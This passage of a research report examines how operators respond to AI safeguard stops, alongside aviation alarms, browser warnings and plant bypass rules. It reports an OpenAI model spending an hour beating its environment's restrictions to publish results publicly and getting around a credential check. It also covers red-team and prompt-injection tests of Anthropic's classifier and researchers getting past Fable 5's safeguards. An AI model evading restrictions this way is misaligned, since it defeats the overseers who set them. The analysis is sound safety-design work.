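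Anthropic also tested how well people notice a dangerous permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

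Anthropic gives enough detail to work out how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it wrongly allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, which is barely better than the classifier alone. The earlier calculation of how much a person can add to an alarm assumed that the person's errors were unrelated to the alarm's, but here the errors seem to overlap. The 5 per cent figure comes from only six rejections, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

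Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains some of this drop. But people who approve without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see a dangerous command.

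The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so someone responsible for a live database might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, it is unclear how many of the 143 rejections came from recognising the danger, since someone rejecting prompts at random would also catch a few dangerous ones.

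Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to favour auto mode. It reports that business customers who use the mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully. The study is good evidence that inattentive people miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about how a careful operator would perform. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

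### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at this level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

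These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers, including Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. He leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each command himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual review when the agent's work will reach other teams. Manual sessions may therefore involve live systems more often, which would lead to more serious harm even if users were more careful.

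The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the two modes may not have had the same share of sessions flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all the sessions they screened could have been higher in auto mode. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions it graded. Session length, on the other hand, may bias the comparison against auto mode, because auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives them more opportunities to do harm.

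Outside testers have examined the classifier, but not the people who use it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the files and systems it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it kept secret.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

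### What operators do after a block

The approval rate for ordinary permission prompts is not an override rate, because these prompts, unlike blocks, do not warn the operator that an action may be dangerous.

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Users approved 97% of permission prompts | Approving an action |
| Users rejected 39% of plans | Approving a plan |
| Testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands | Noticing a danger without a warning |
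| 25% of sessions started with permission checks off | Circumventing the prompts |
| 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm | Results of using each mode |

None of these figures measures how often operators accept or override a block, possibly in part because the agent usually responds first. Vorwerck describes the Nuro engineer starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. If a classifier blocked a command at 2 a.m., the agent would have to try another approach, and the engineer might never learn of the block.

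When auto mode reaches its limit, it goes back to manual approval and the operator has to decide whether to allow each command. If operators treated these prompts like any others, they would approve nearly all of them, including one for a command that the classifier had just blocked. Or they might be more careful because the agent has stopped unexpectedly. Anthropic's figures do not separate these prompts from ordinary ones.

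Gusto found that about 10 per cent of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Kunsman's account is the closest thing to a report of an operator accepting a stop. He told Vorwerck that the classifier explained its reasons when it stopped him, and that the agent had been drifting from his original request. He thought the stop was justified. Vorwerck's article was written for Anthropic's website about customers who like auto mode, so it is unlikely to include people who found the blocks intolerable.

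### A monitor that pauses long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an automatic stop that the user may lift. OpenAI had let a limited group use an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its environment, then published the results on a public website. In another case, it got around an automatic check for login credentials. OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents.

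Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can do harm even if each step looks acceptable. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then review what the model did and let it continue if the alarm was false.

The user has more information than someone who is told only that a provider has blocked a request. OpenAI also made the session's actions and the monitor's interventions easier to inspect. But a session may contain hours or days of work, and the person checking it is often the one waiting for the result. In the control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students readily checked alarms when a check took eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Reading a long session takes much longer and may not show whether the monitor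 was right to intervene.

OpenAI does not report how often users resumed a paused session, or how often they were right to do so. It describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Early users therefore probably faced many false alarms.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it could run. The severity of such a miss depends on what else is running on the machine.

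OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That period covers only limited internal use, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

### Requests rerouted to an older model

Some safeguards let work continue by automatically transferring flagged requests to a less capable model. This transfer is called a *fallback*. OpenAI began using one in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automatic monitors might affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, flagged requests went to the older GPT-5.2, and users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

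When OpenAI wrote that guidance, only a test version of its command-line program told users that it had rerouted a request. The company expected to add notices to its other programs within days. On 12 February, a user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, started a thread titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Codex had become much slower that afternoon and its answers felt different, so the user turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name in them. The rerouting later returned, even though the user had verified their identity.

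OpenAI's checks at this time applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious task could affect unrelated work. The company planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. This would probably limit the damage from a false alarm, much as Firefox blocked only the dangerous part of a web page where Chrome blocked the whole page.

A bug also seems to have caused some of the rerouting. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, but gave no evidence for the bug. Another commenter objected to paying for a request that a worse model had answered. On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out, while others praised the model.

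Some users in these threads noticed the restriction and disliked it. The threads cannot establish how common this reaction was, because people who accepted the older model or never noticed the change had little reason to post.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may temporarily withdraw a model from businesses that build products on it if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business does not give each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day suspension ends can contact support. A developer can therefore lose access to a model because of a colleague's request, without having seen the request or being able to judge whether it was dangerous.

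### Hidden restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately hid one restriction on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The technical documentation said the model would identify requests about developing the most advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Many users objected, and by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

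Anthropic hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard by changing their requests until one gets through, and making a safeguard robust against this takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch the model quickly with very few false positives. If so, honest users would have faced fewer false positives than under a broader, visible safeguard.

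But the users it did affect could not comply, override or complain, because they did not know anything had happened. They might have relied on a poor answer or blamed their own instructions for it. A researcher comparing AI models could have published a wrong result. Hiding the restriction also prevented the complaints that would have revealed false alarms, so outsiders could not check the claim that these were rare. Users may also discover a hidden restriction quickly. The Codex user found the rerouting within hours, and a determined attacker could probably detect a deliberate restriction in a similar way.

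Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and that users should know which safeguards apply and why. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should stop refusing this kind of request altogether.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all users because of a US government order about foreign nationals. Customers could not check the reasons for the shutdown or overrule it.

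*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the dispute, reports that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By this account, attackers could have gotten the same results without the technique.

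Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, though other researchers with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The company reviewed the evidence with the government over about two weeks, while the models were unavailable.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic thanked its users for bearing with the disruption but did not report how they had coped. The suspension covered only two models, so customers could switch to another one. Those who had built their work around Fable 5 in its first three days may have lost time, but most customers probably did not depend on it yet. A suspension of the same length a year after launch could do far more damage.

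### Deliberate false alarms

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no false-alarm rate.

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that didn't look very clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it makes the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous request. The margin also limits the damage when someone finds a narrow way past the classifiers, because the requests that get through may still be harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had reached only this kind of borderline material.

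Anthropic set its widest margin in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Harmful and legitimate requests can look alike, since researchers may need to grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine against it. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

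In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Users can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gain much less.

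The reduction gives a rough idea of how often the original stops were wrong. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one rightly caught, at least 850 of every 1,000 original fallbacks were false alarms, and the predictive value was at most 15 per cent. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it does not publish a miss rate, so some of the 850 may have been correct stops that the new classifier would miss.

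The safeguard may still be justified, because a false alarm in biology usually just gives the user a weaker answer, while Anthropic fears that a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. But users with no harmful intentions will see only false alarms, so they have good reason to consider the safeguard useless to them, even if it protects other people.

Within about five weeks, Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier stricter and its biology classifier more permissive. Users who had learned to distrust biology blocks in June could therefore be wrong to distrust them in August, and they could infer little about cybersecurity blocks from that experience. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, an alarm's reliability usually stayed the same long enough for people to learn it.

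### What users can do after a fallback

Anthropic now notifies users of each fallback and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the options for users of the newer Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Like the filter in the Cursor threads, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and saved memories, so users may still not know what caused the fallback.

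Users can comply by doing nothing, and their work continues with the weaker model until they switch back. Someone who overlooks the notice may finish a long task with a model they did not choose. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged material is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying again. It also invites users to report mistakes, and organisations doing legitimate security or biology work can apply for looser restrictions.

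Users may also have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that certain classifiers, including the one for biology, block before the model answers. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it does so only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. A user with one mistaken block pays much less than an attacker who tries thousands of variations, but still pays without getting an answer.

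Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. A pause is harder to overlook than an automatic switch, but an agent working overnight would have to wait until someone came back.

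## Tests of training and interface design

Training or a better interface can make operators comply with stops more often, but this helps only if they do not also obey many more needless ones. A good test would count responses to correct and needless stops separately. This is possible in laboratory experiments, where the experimenters know which alarms are true, but mostly not in studies of real pilots and web users.

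### Simulator training without warning

According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots whose simulator training included unannounced collision-avoidance orders tended to respond better to real orders than pilots who were told in training that an order was coming. Blajev and Drozdowski attribute this to the training and write that realistic, unannounced scenarios make pilots less likely to disregard an order.

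A survey cannot establish that unannounced practice improves crews' responses, because an airline that surprises its crews in the simulator may also train them more often or review their flights more closely. A better test would randomly assign crews to announced or unannounced practice, then surprise both groups with an order some months later. The claim is still plausible, because a pilot who gets a real order must recognise it and drop whatever they were doing before starting the manoeuvre, and announced practice trains only the manoeuvre.

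The survey also found gaps in what pilots practise. No type of order featured in more than 80 per cent of training, and orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude featured in only about 30 per cent. About 5 per cent of the pilots involved in a case of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training cannot explain most cases.

Pilots get most of their experience with orders from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, in training. Airbus, in *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021), cites a recommendation that pilots practise responding to these orders at least once every three years, whereas a pilot in busy European airspace may get a real one about once every eight years.

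After the Colgan Air crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots of aircraft with a stick pusher experience the device in a simulator, and that airlines train pilots for unexpected stalls. The FAA made practice with the pusher compulsory in a 2013 rule. The training is meant to help pilots recognise the push as part of the recovery, which the Colgan captain apparently did not. Airliners stall so rarely that years without a similar crash would be little evidence that the training works. A simulator trial could test it by comparing how often pilots with and without earlier practice pull against the pusher in a surprise stall.

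### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Surprise drills and stick-pusher practice teach people to comply, while other training teaches them to doubt the machine by letting them work with it while it makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this second approach in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

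The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail. It then worked perfectly throughout training for one group but failed to report two of the ten training faults for the other. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about possible failures, 80 per cent overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, apparently because experiencing a miss had affected the first group more than the verbal warning had.

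At the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had experienced misses did about as badly as the others. They looked at more readings while the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later ones more carefully, but did not watch more closely while the aid was silent. Trainees seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail.

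More thorough checking helped, but it was not always enough. On the earlier faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. Yet about a fifth of those who followed it did so after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The experiment fits that conclusion, since training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small, with about a dozen students in each group, and students were tested on the day they were trained, so the benefit may not last.

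This training could backfire for operators who cannot verify a stop. The students in the spacecraft experiment could open more readings when they had doubts, but an operator who has no readings to check can act on doubt only by overriding. In the control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who learned that most alarms were false tended to ignore them when they had no way to check. In a realistic course on Anthropic's classifier, with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, trainees would see about five needless stops for every correct one. Many would probably conclude that they should override, even though complying is the better choice when a missed hazard does 100 times the harm of a needless stop.

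Such a course would therefore have to explain why a stop that is probably wrong can still be worth obeying. It should also teach trainees to recognise the failures that justify an override. For example, telling the 737 MAX crews only that MCAS could be wrong would not have helped them much. Bahner and colleagues' experiment did not include false alarms, so it cannot show whether people trained on failures become better at choosing which stops to override or just override more often.

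### Alarms that show how likely the hazard is

A graded alarm has more than one level, such as red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a graded alarm with a single-level one. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied more with its top level, and did better at both the alarm task and their other work.

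*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a single-level alarm with a graded one. People answered about 70 per cent of alarms from the single-level system, which was right 43 per cent of the time. With the graded system, they answered 99 per cent of red alarms, of which 88 per cent were true, and 31 per cent of yellow warnings, of which 29 per cent were true. They answered fewer alerts overall with the graded system but were better at choosing which to answer.

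Wiczorek and colleagues then gave 44 students an alarm with one, two or three levels in a simulated chemical plant. Each version gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 29 of them true. The students had no other information, so we can estimate their mistakes from the number of alerts they answered at each level.

| Alarm | Alerts answered | Needless responses (estimate) | True alerts ignored (estimate) |
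|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Two levels | 28 of 68 | 10 | 12 |
| Three levels | 29 of 68 | 9 | 9 |

Both graded alarms significantly reduced needless responses, but the differences in ignored hazards could be due to chance. The extra levels may not explain the drop in needless responses. With three levels, students responded to only 1 of 34 alerts at the lowest level, treating it almost like a green light. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that a single-level alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an experiment with student pilots in which three-level alerts were no better than two-level ones.

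The students were right to ignore most yellow warnings because a missed hazard and an unnecessary response lost them the same number of points. If a missed hazard had lost them 100 times as many points as an unnecessary response, they should have responded to every warning in the experiment. A label such as "possible hazard" can therefore be accurate and still lead people to choose wrongly. The notice should also describe how much harm could follow and recommend a response.

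A low warning level is also useless if its warnings are hardly ever right. Anthropic's classifier could provide two levels, because its first stage flags many actions that its second stage then clears. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, warning users about the cleared actions would add about 81,000 warnings to the roughly 4,830 stops per million actions. Only about 1 in 800 of these added warnings would be correct. Even if a missed hazard were 100 times as bad as a needless stop, users should ignore these warnings, and they might then start to overlook the useful stops.

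Wiczorek and Manzey also let some people check alerts against the underlying data. Checking improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm. It made their other work worse with the single-level alarm but not with the graded one, perhaps because people using the graded alarm saved their checks for the doubtful cases. A graded alarm with a way to check gave the best results.

### A browser warning that people obeyed without understanding

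Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to help users understand the danger or, failing that, to steer them toward the safe choice. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested both effects in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They replaced the technical text with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They also gave the safe choice a bright blue button and made the override a plain text link that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced".

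To separate the effect of the text from that of the design, Felt and colleagues assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings. Each warning appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Warning | Obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design with grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design with yellow background | 53.3% |

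The design accounted for nearly all of the difference. Compliance rose from 37 to 62 per cent after Google released the grey version to everyone, and it was still 61 per cent several months later, so novelty alone probably does not explain the increase.

Users understood the risks little better than before. In an online survey about the warning texts, 49 per cent of people who saw the new warning correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 38 per cent for the old one. The only other answer was that their computer might get malware, so guessing would have produced about 50 per cent. When the survey asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18 per cent chose bank statements, while 65 per cent thought that everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

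Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they do not know how much of the extra compliance was justified. Suppose 1 warning in 100 is real and the new design affects responses to real and false warnings equally. For every 10,000 warnings, users would obey about 2,500 more, about 25 of them real. The redesign would be worthwhile if falling for an attack did more than 99 times the harm of needlessly leaving a website. That may well be true for a bank's website, but it is less likely for a site that holds no private information.

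Some users may also have missed the hidden link and switched to another browser. Felt and colleagues monitored Google's help pages and found no complaints from people who could not find the link, but they could not measure switching. A developer who cannot see how to contest an AI safeguard's block could similarly move to another model without complaining.

### Fewer orders and an autopilot that follows them

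Airbus has tried to reduce both needless collision-avoidance orders and the work of obeying them. Its first measure, TCAP, applies when an aircraft is about to level off near another. When TCAS gives its early traffic warning, the autopilot slows the climb or descent to avoid triggering an order. Rosenkrans (2011) quotes an Airbus representative as saying that more than half of all orders in Europe come from the two situations TCAP addresses. That is the share TCAP could affect if every aircraft had it, not a measured reduction.

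If TCAP works, pilots could appear to become less obedient. In EUROCONTROL's radar study, roughly three-quarters of the scored orders were to level off, and pilots followed these about twice as often as orders to climb or descend. If TCAP prevented half of the level-off orders and pilots behaved as before, the share of orders they followed would fall from about 55 to 50 per cent, even though they would disobey fewer orders in total.

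Airbus's second measure lets the autopilot fly the order, so pilots comply by leaving it on. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft, crews kept the autopilot on for 91 per cent of orders. Assuming the system flew those orders correctly, compliance was much higher than the 55 per cent in the radar study. But Airbus makes the system, and the two figures come from different aircraft and measure different things. The sample may also be small, at about 160 orders if the flights averaged eight hours and orders were as common as in busy European airspace.

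SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from a European air traffic research programme, would not let crews switch off the automatic response beforehand. They could prevent it only by putting TCAS, the collision avoidance system, in the mode that gives no orders. Pilots can still easily override the autopilot by disconnecting it.

The requirements also help pilots see that the autopilot is following the order. When TCAS orders a climb or descent, the autopilot aims for 200 feet per minute more than the order requires, which puts the needle clearly inside the green area of the display. Airbus's trials had found that a needle at the edge could mislead pilots. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots to monitor the response and take over if the autopilot does not reach the required vertical speed. Pilots who rely on the system may watch it less closely,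 so they still need to practise flying the orders by hand.

When a conflict ends, TCAS announces it and the autopilot steers the aircraft back toward the selected altitude. An AI safeguard could halt an agent just as automatically, but there is often no comparable signal that it is safe to continue, so a person or a system must determine when the agent can resume.

### Four aims that can conflict

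These measures have different aims, and some improve decisions more than others.

| Aim | Supporting evidence | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Students in the control-room experiments answered a larger share of alarms when more were true | Justified, if the safeguard does not start missing more hazards |
| A reason the operator can use | The heat image in the control-room experiments let students tell true alarms from false ones | Justified, if the reason separates correct stops from needless ones |
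| A cheap, safe way to continue | Airbus found that crews usually let the autopilot fly the order | Makes more stops worth obeying |
| A slower or costlier override | The Philadelphia prescribing trial, and partly the browser redesign by Felt and colleagues | More compliance, whether or not the stop is right |

In the evacuation simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to follow a robot. But a persuasive explanation could do that even when the robot is wrong, so greater compliance does not necessarily mean better decisions. To test whether explaining an AI block helps, researchers would need to explain both correct and needless blocks and see whether people respond to them differently.

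If software reduces the harm done by needless stops, operators should obey more stops. In the earlier example, a missed hazard does 20 times the harm of a needless stop, so an operator should comply only if the stop has at least about a 5 per cent chance of being right, and should override one with a 2 per cent chance. If the software saves the agent's work so that a needless stop does only a tenth as much harm as before, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent and the operator should comply with the same stop, even though the classifier and the operator's beliefs have not changed.

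A slower override can make operators less likely to comply. If they have to wait hours for someone to lift a needless stop, the stop does more harm and switching to another model becomes more attractive. Felt and colleagues cite experiments in which hiding the override or adding clicks increased compliance by 2 to 15 per cent, so small obstacles may not achieve much.

The other aims conflict too. Reducing false alarms can increase misses, and a detailed reason can help an attacker or the agent as well as the operator. An easy way to continue may let the agent reach the same harmful result by another route. It therefore makes sense to start by improving accuracy and reducing the harm from needless stops, and to make overriding harder only where a review shows that most overrides are mistakes.

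### A design for the halted repair job

In the Cursor thread, a block stopped an agent partway through repairing a developer's files and did not identify the file or rule involved. The measures above could improve this design, but nobody has tested them together on AI agents.

The notice should identify the blocked action, the file or message that set off the classifier, and the general kind of danger. It should list the files the agent has already changed, because a half-finished repair could cause its own problems. It should also give the share of similar stops that reviewers found correct, how much harm a real hazard could do, and a recommended response. The safe choice should be the most prominent one. The exact detection rule can stay secret, and the notice can appear where the agent cannot read it.

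The blocked action and any steps that depend on it should stay frozen. The agent should lose permission to change the affected files but could continue with unrelated work, such as listing the remaining encoding errors without repairing them. If the safeguard cannot identify the dangerous step, it should freeze the whole session. In either case, the software should keep the original files and record where the agent stopped, so that the developer can undo the partial repair or continue it later. Herrmann similarly argues that people should be able to interrupt an automated process without ending it, unlike with an emergency stop button. Saving files is easy in a code repository, but it would not undo a message the agent had sent or a change it had made to a live service.

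Whoever releases a stopped agent should have evidence relevant to that particular stop. If the stop depends on the purpose of the work, the developer may be able to settle it by showing who authorised the work. If it depends on what a command would do, someone who is not waiting for the result should replay the command on an isolated copy of the project and approve it only if the replay shows no harm. In urgent cases, the reviewer must be able to answer before the delay does serious damage, or the design will repeat the problem that ended the Philadelphia trial.

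A release should cover only the reviewed action and then expire. In Herrmann's concept, an intervention ends by itself after a set time or event, so the user does not have to remember to restore normal operation. This would address a problem in the German factories, where workers often left guards disabled after finishing the task that required disabling them.

Afterward, reviewers should examine some of the stops that developers obeyed as well as those they overrode, and tell the developers which were correct. IATA and EUROCONTROL similarly recommend checking, after a collision-avoidance order, whether the crew reported it and responded in time, and whether anyone reviewed the flight data. This feedback would give developers some of what the laboratory students knew about their alarms. But developers who learn that five in six stops were needless may start ignoring all stops, so the feedback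 should also describe the harm that the correct ones prevented.

The organisation could also run occasional drills on a copy of a project, with some correct stops and some needless ones. Developers should know that drills happen but not when. Instructors could then see who obeys the correct stops and who gets the needless ones lifted, instead of rewarding people for obeying every stop.

| Part of the design | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
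|---|---|---|
| Prominent safe choice | More web users obeyed a warning | Developers would respond similarly, and mostly to correct stops |
| Likelihood of a hazard | Students made fewer needless responses | Operators would weigh the likelihood against the possible harm |
| Evidence about the stop | Students decided better with a perfect check | A file name or a replay would be informative enough |
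| Partial freeze and saved work | No direct test, though Firefox blocked only the dangerous part of a page | The safeguard can isolate the danger, and fewer developers would switch to another model |
| Independent, temporary release | No direct test | A reviewer would decide better than the developer and quickly enough |
| Feedback and surprise drills | Students learned from failures, and a survey linked unannounced practice to better responses | Developers would improve at telling correct stops from needless ones |

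## Rules on who may override a stop and who checks that it works

An operator who cannot verify a particular stop can still have good reason to comply if an independent body has measured the safeguard's error rate. Similarly, people trust the brakes on a lift because an inspector has tested them.

With published error rates, an operator can decide whether to comply with a stop by estimating how often actions are dangerous, which is easier than judging a single blocked command. Suppose a missed hazard does 100 times the harm of a needless stop. If the error rates Anthropic gives for its Claude Code classifier are right, the operator should comply as long as more than about 1 action in 20,000 is dangerous. If the true false-alarm rate were ten times as high, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000. The answer therefore depends on figures that come mostly from the company selling the product.

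### What an independent check would have to measure

To measure false alarms, testers need harmless work that resembles the operator's own. Sessions of Anthropic's employees may not resemble it, so the tester would have to publish separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of work.

Misses are harder to measure because real dangerous actions are rare. A tester who tries 29 dangerous actions and sees no miss can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 actions without a miss. Anthropic had only 52 real examples. Even a perfect score applies only to hazards like those in the test, and attackers will look for others.

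The tester must also check whether a stop halts the agent's activity. Blocking its next command may not stop programs it has already started or jobs it has scheduled for later. The test should not depend on the agent's cooperation. It should record whether everything stays stopped, what state the work is left in, and how long stopping takes, since an agent can delete a database in seconds.

Results like these go out of date when a company retunes its classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's, so a certificate would have to name the version tested and expire when the company changes it. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs' outside tests of Anthropic's coding classifier concern misses, but an operator deciding whether to obey a stop also needs to know the false-alarm rate.

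### Bypassing a safety function in a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries have long had rules for checking and overriding automatic stops. The international standard IEC 61511 covers their automatic safety functions, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades these functions by how often they fail when needed, and even the lowest grade requires fewer than one failure in ten on average. A function that missed 17 per cent of hazards, as Anthropic's classifier did, would not qualify for any grade. The comparison is loose, because the grades mainly reflect equipment breaking down, while a classifier can work as designed and still misjudge a command.

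The standard also requires the plant's owner to specify how many needless shutdowns are acceptable, to test the functions periodically, and to have them assessed by a team that includes someone from outside the design project.

Staff sometimes have to bypass a safety function, for example to replace a sensor. Under the standard and regulators' guidance, they may do so only with a recorded reason, a time limit, a second person's approval and substitute protection. The substitute might be a worker who watches a separate pressure gauge and can shut the plant down.

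The time limit on a bypass matters because the risk grows the longer the bypass lasts. Suppose a plant needs a particular safety function once every two years on average. The chance of needing it during an eight-hour bypass is about 1 in 2,200. If someone forgets to restore the function for a year, the chance is about 39 per cent. An AI agent can reach the same risk much faster. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent that takes 500 actions in an hour has about a 39 per cent chance of taking at least one dangerous action. A bypass for an agent should therefore cover a set number of actions, or only the one action that someone has reviewed.

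Requiring a second person to approve an override reduces mistaken overrides but also blocks some justified ones. Suppose two people each wrongly approve 10 per cent of unsafe requests and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. If both must approve and their errors are independent, they approve only 1 per cent of the unsafe requests but refuse 19 per cent of the safe ones. If the second person only reads the first one's summary, their errors will not be independent and the benefit will be smaller.

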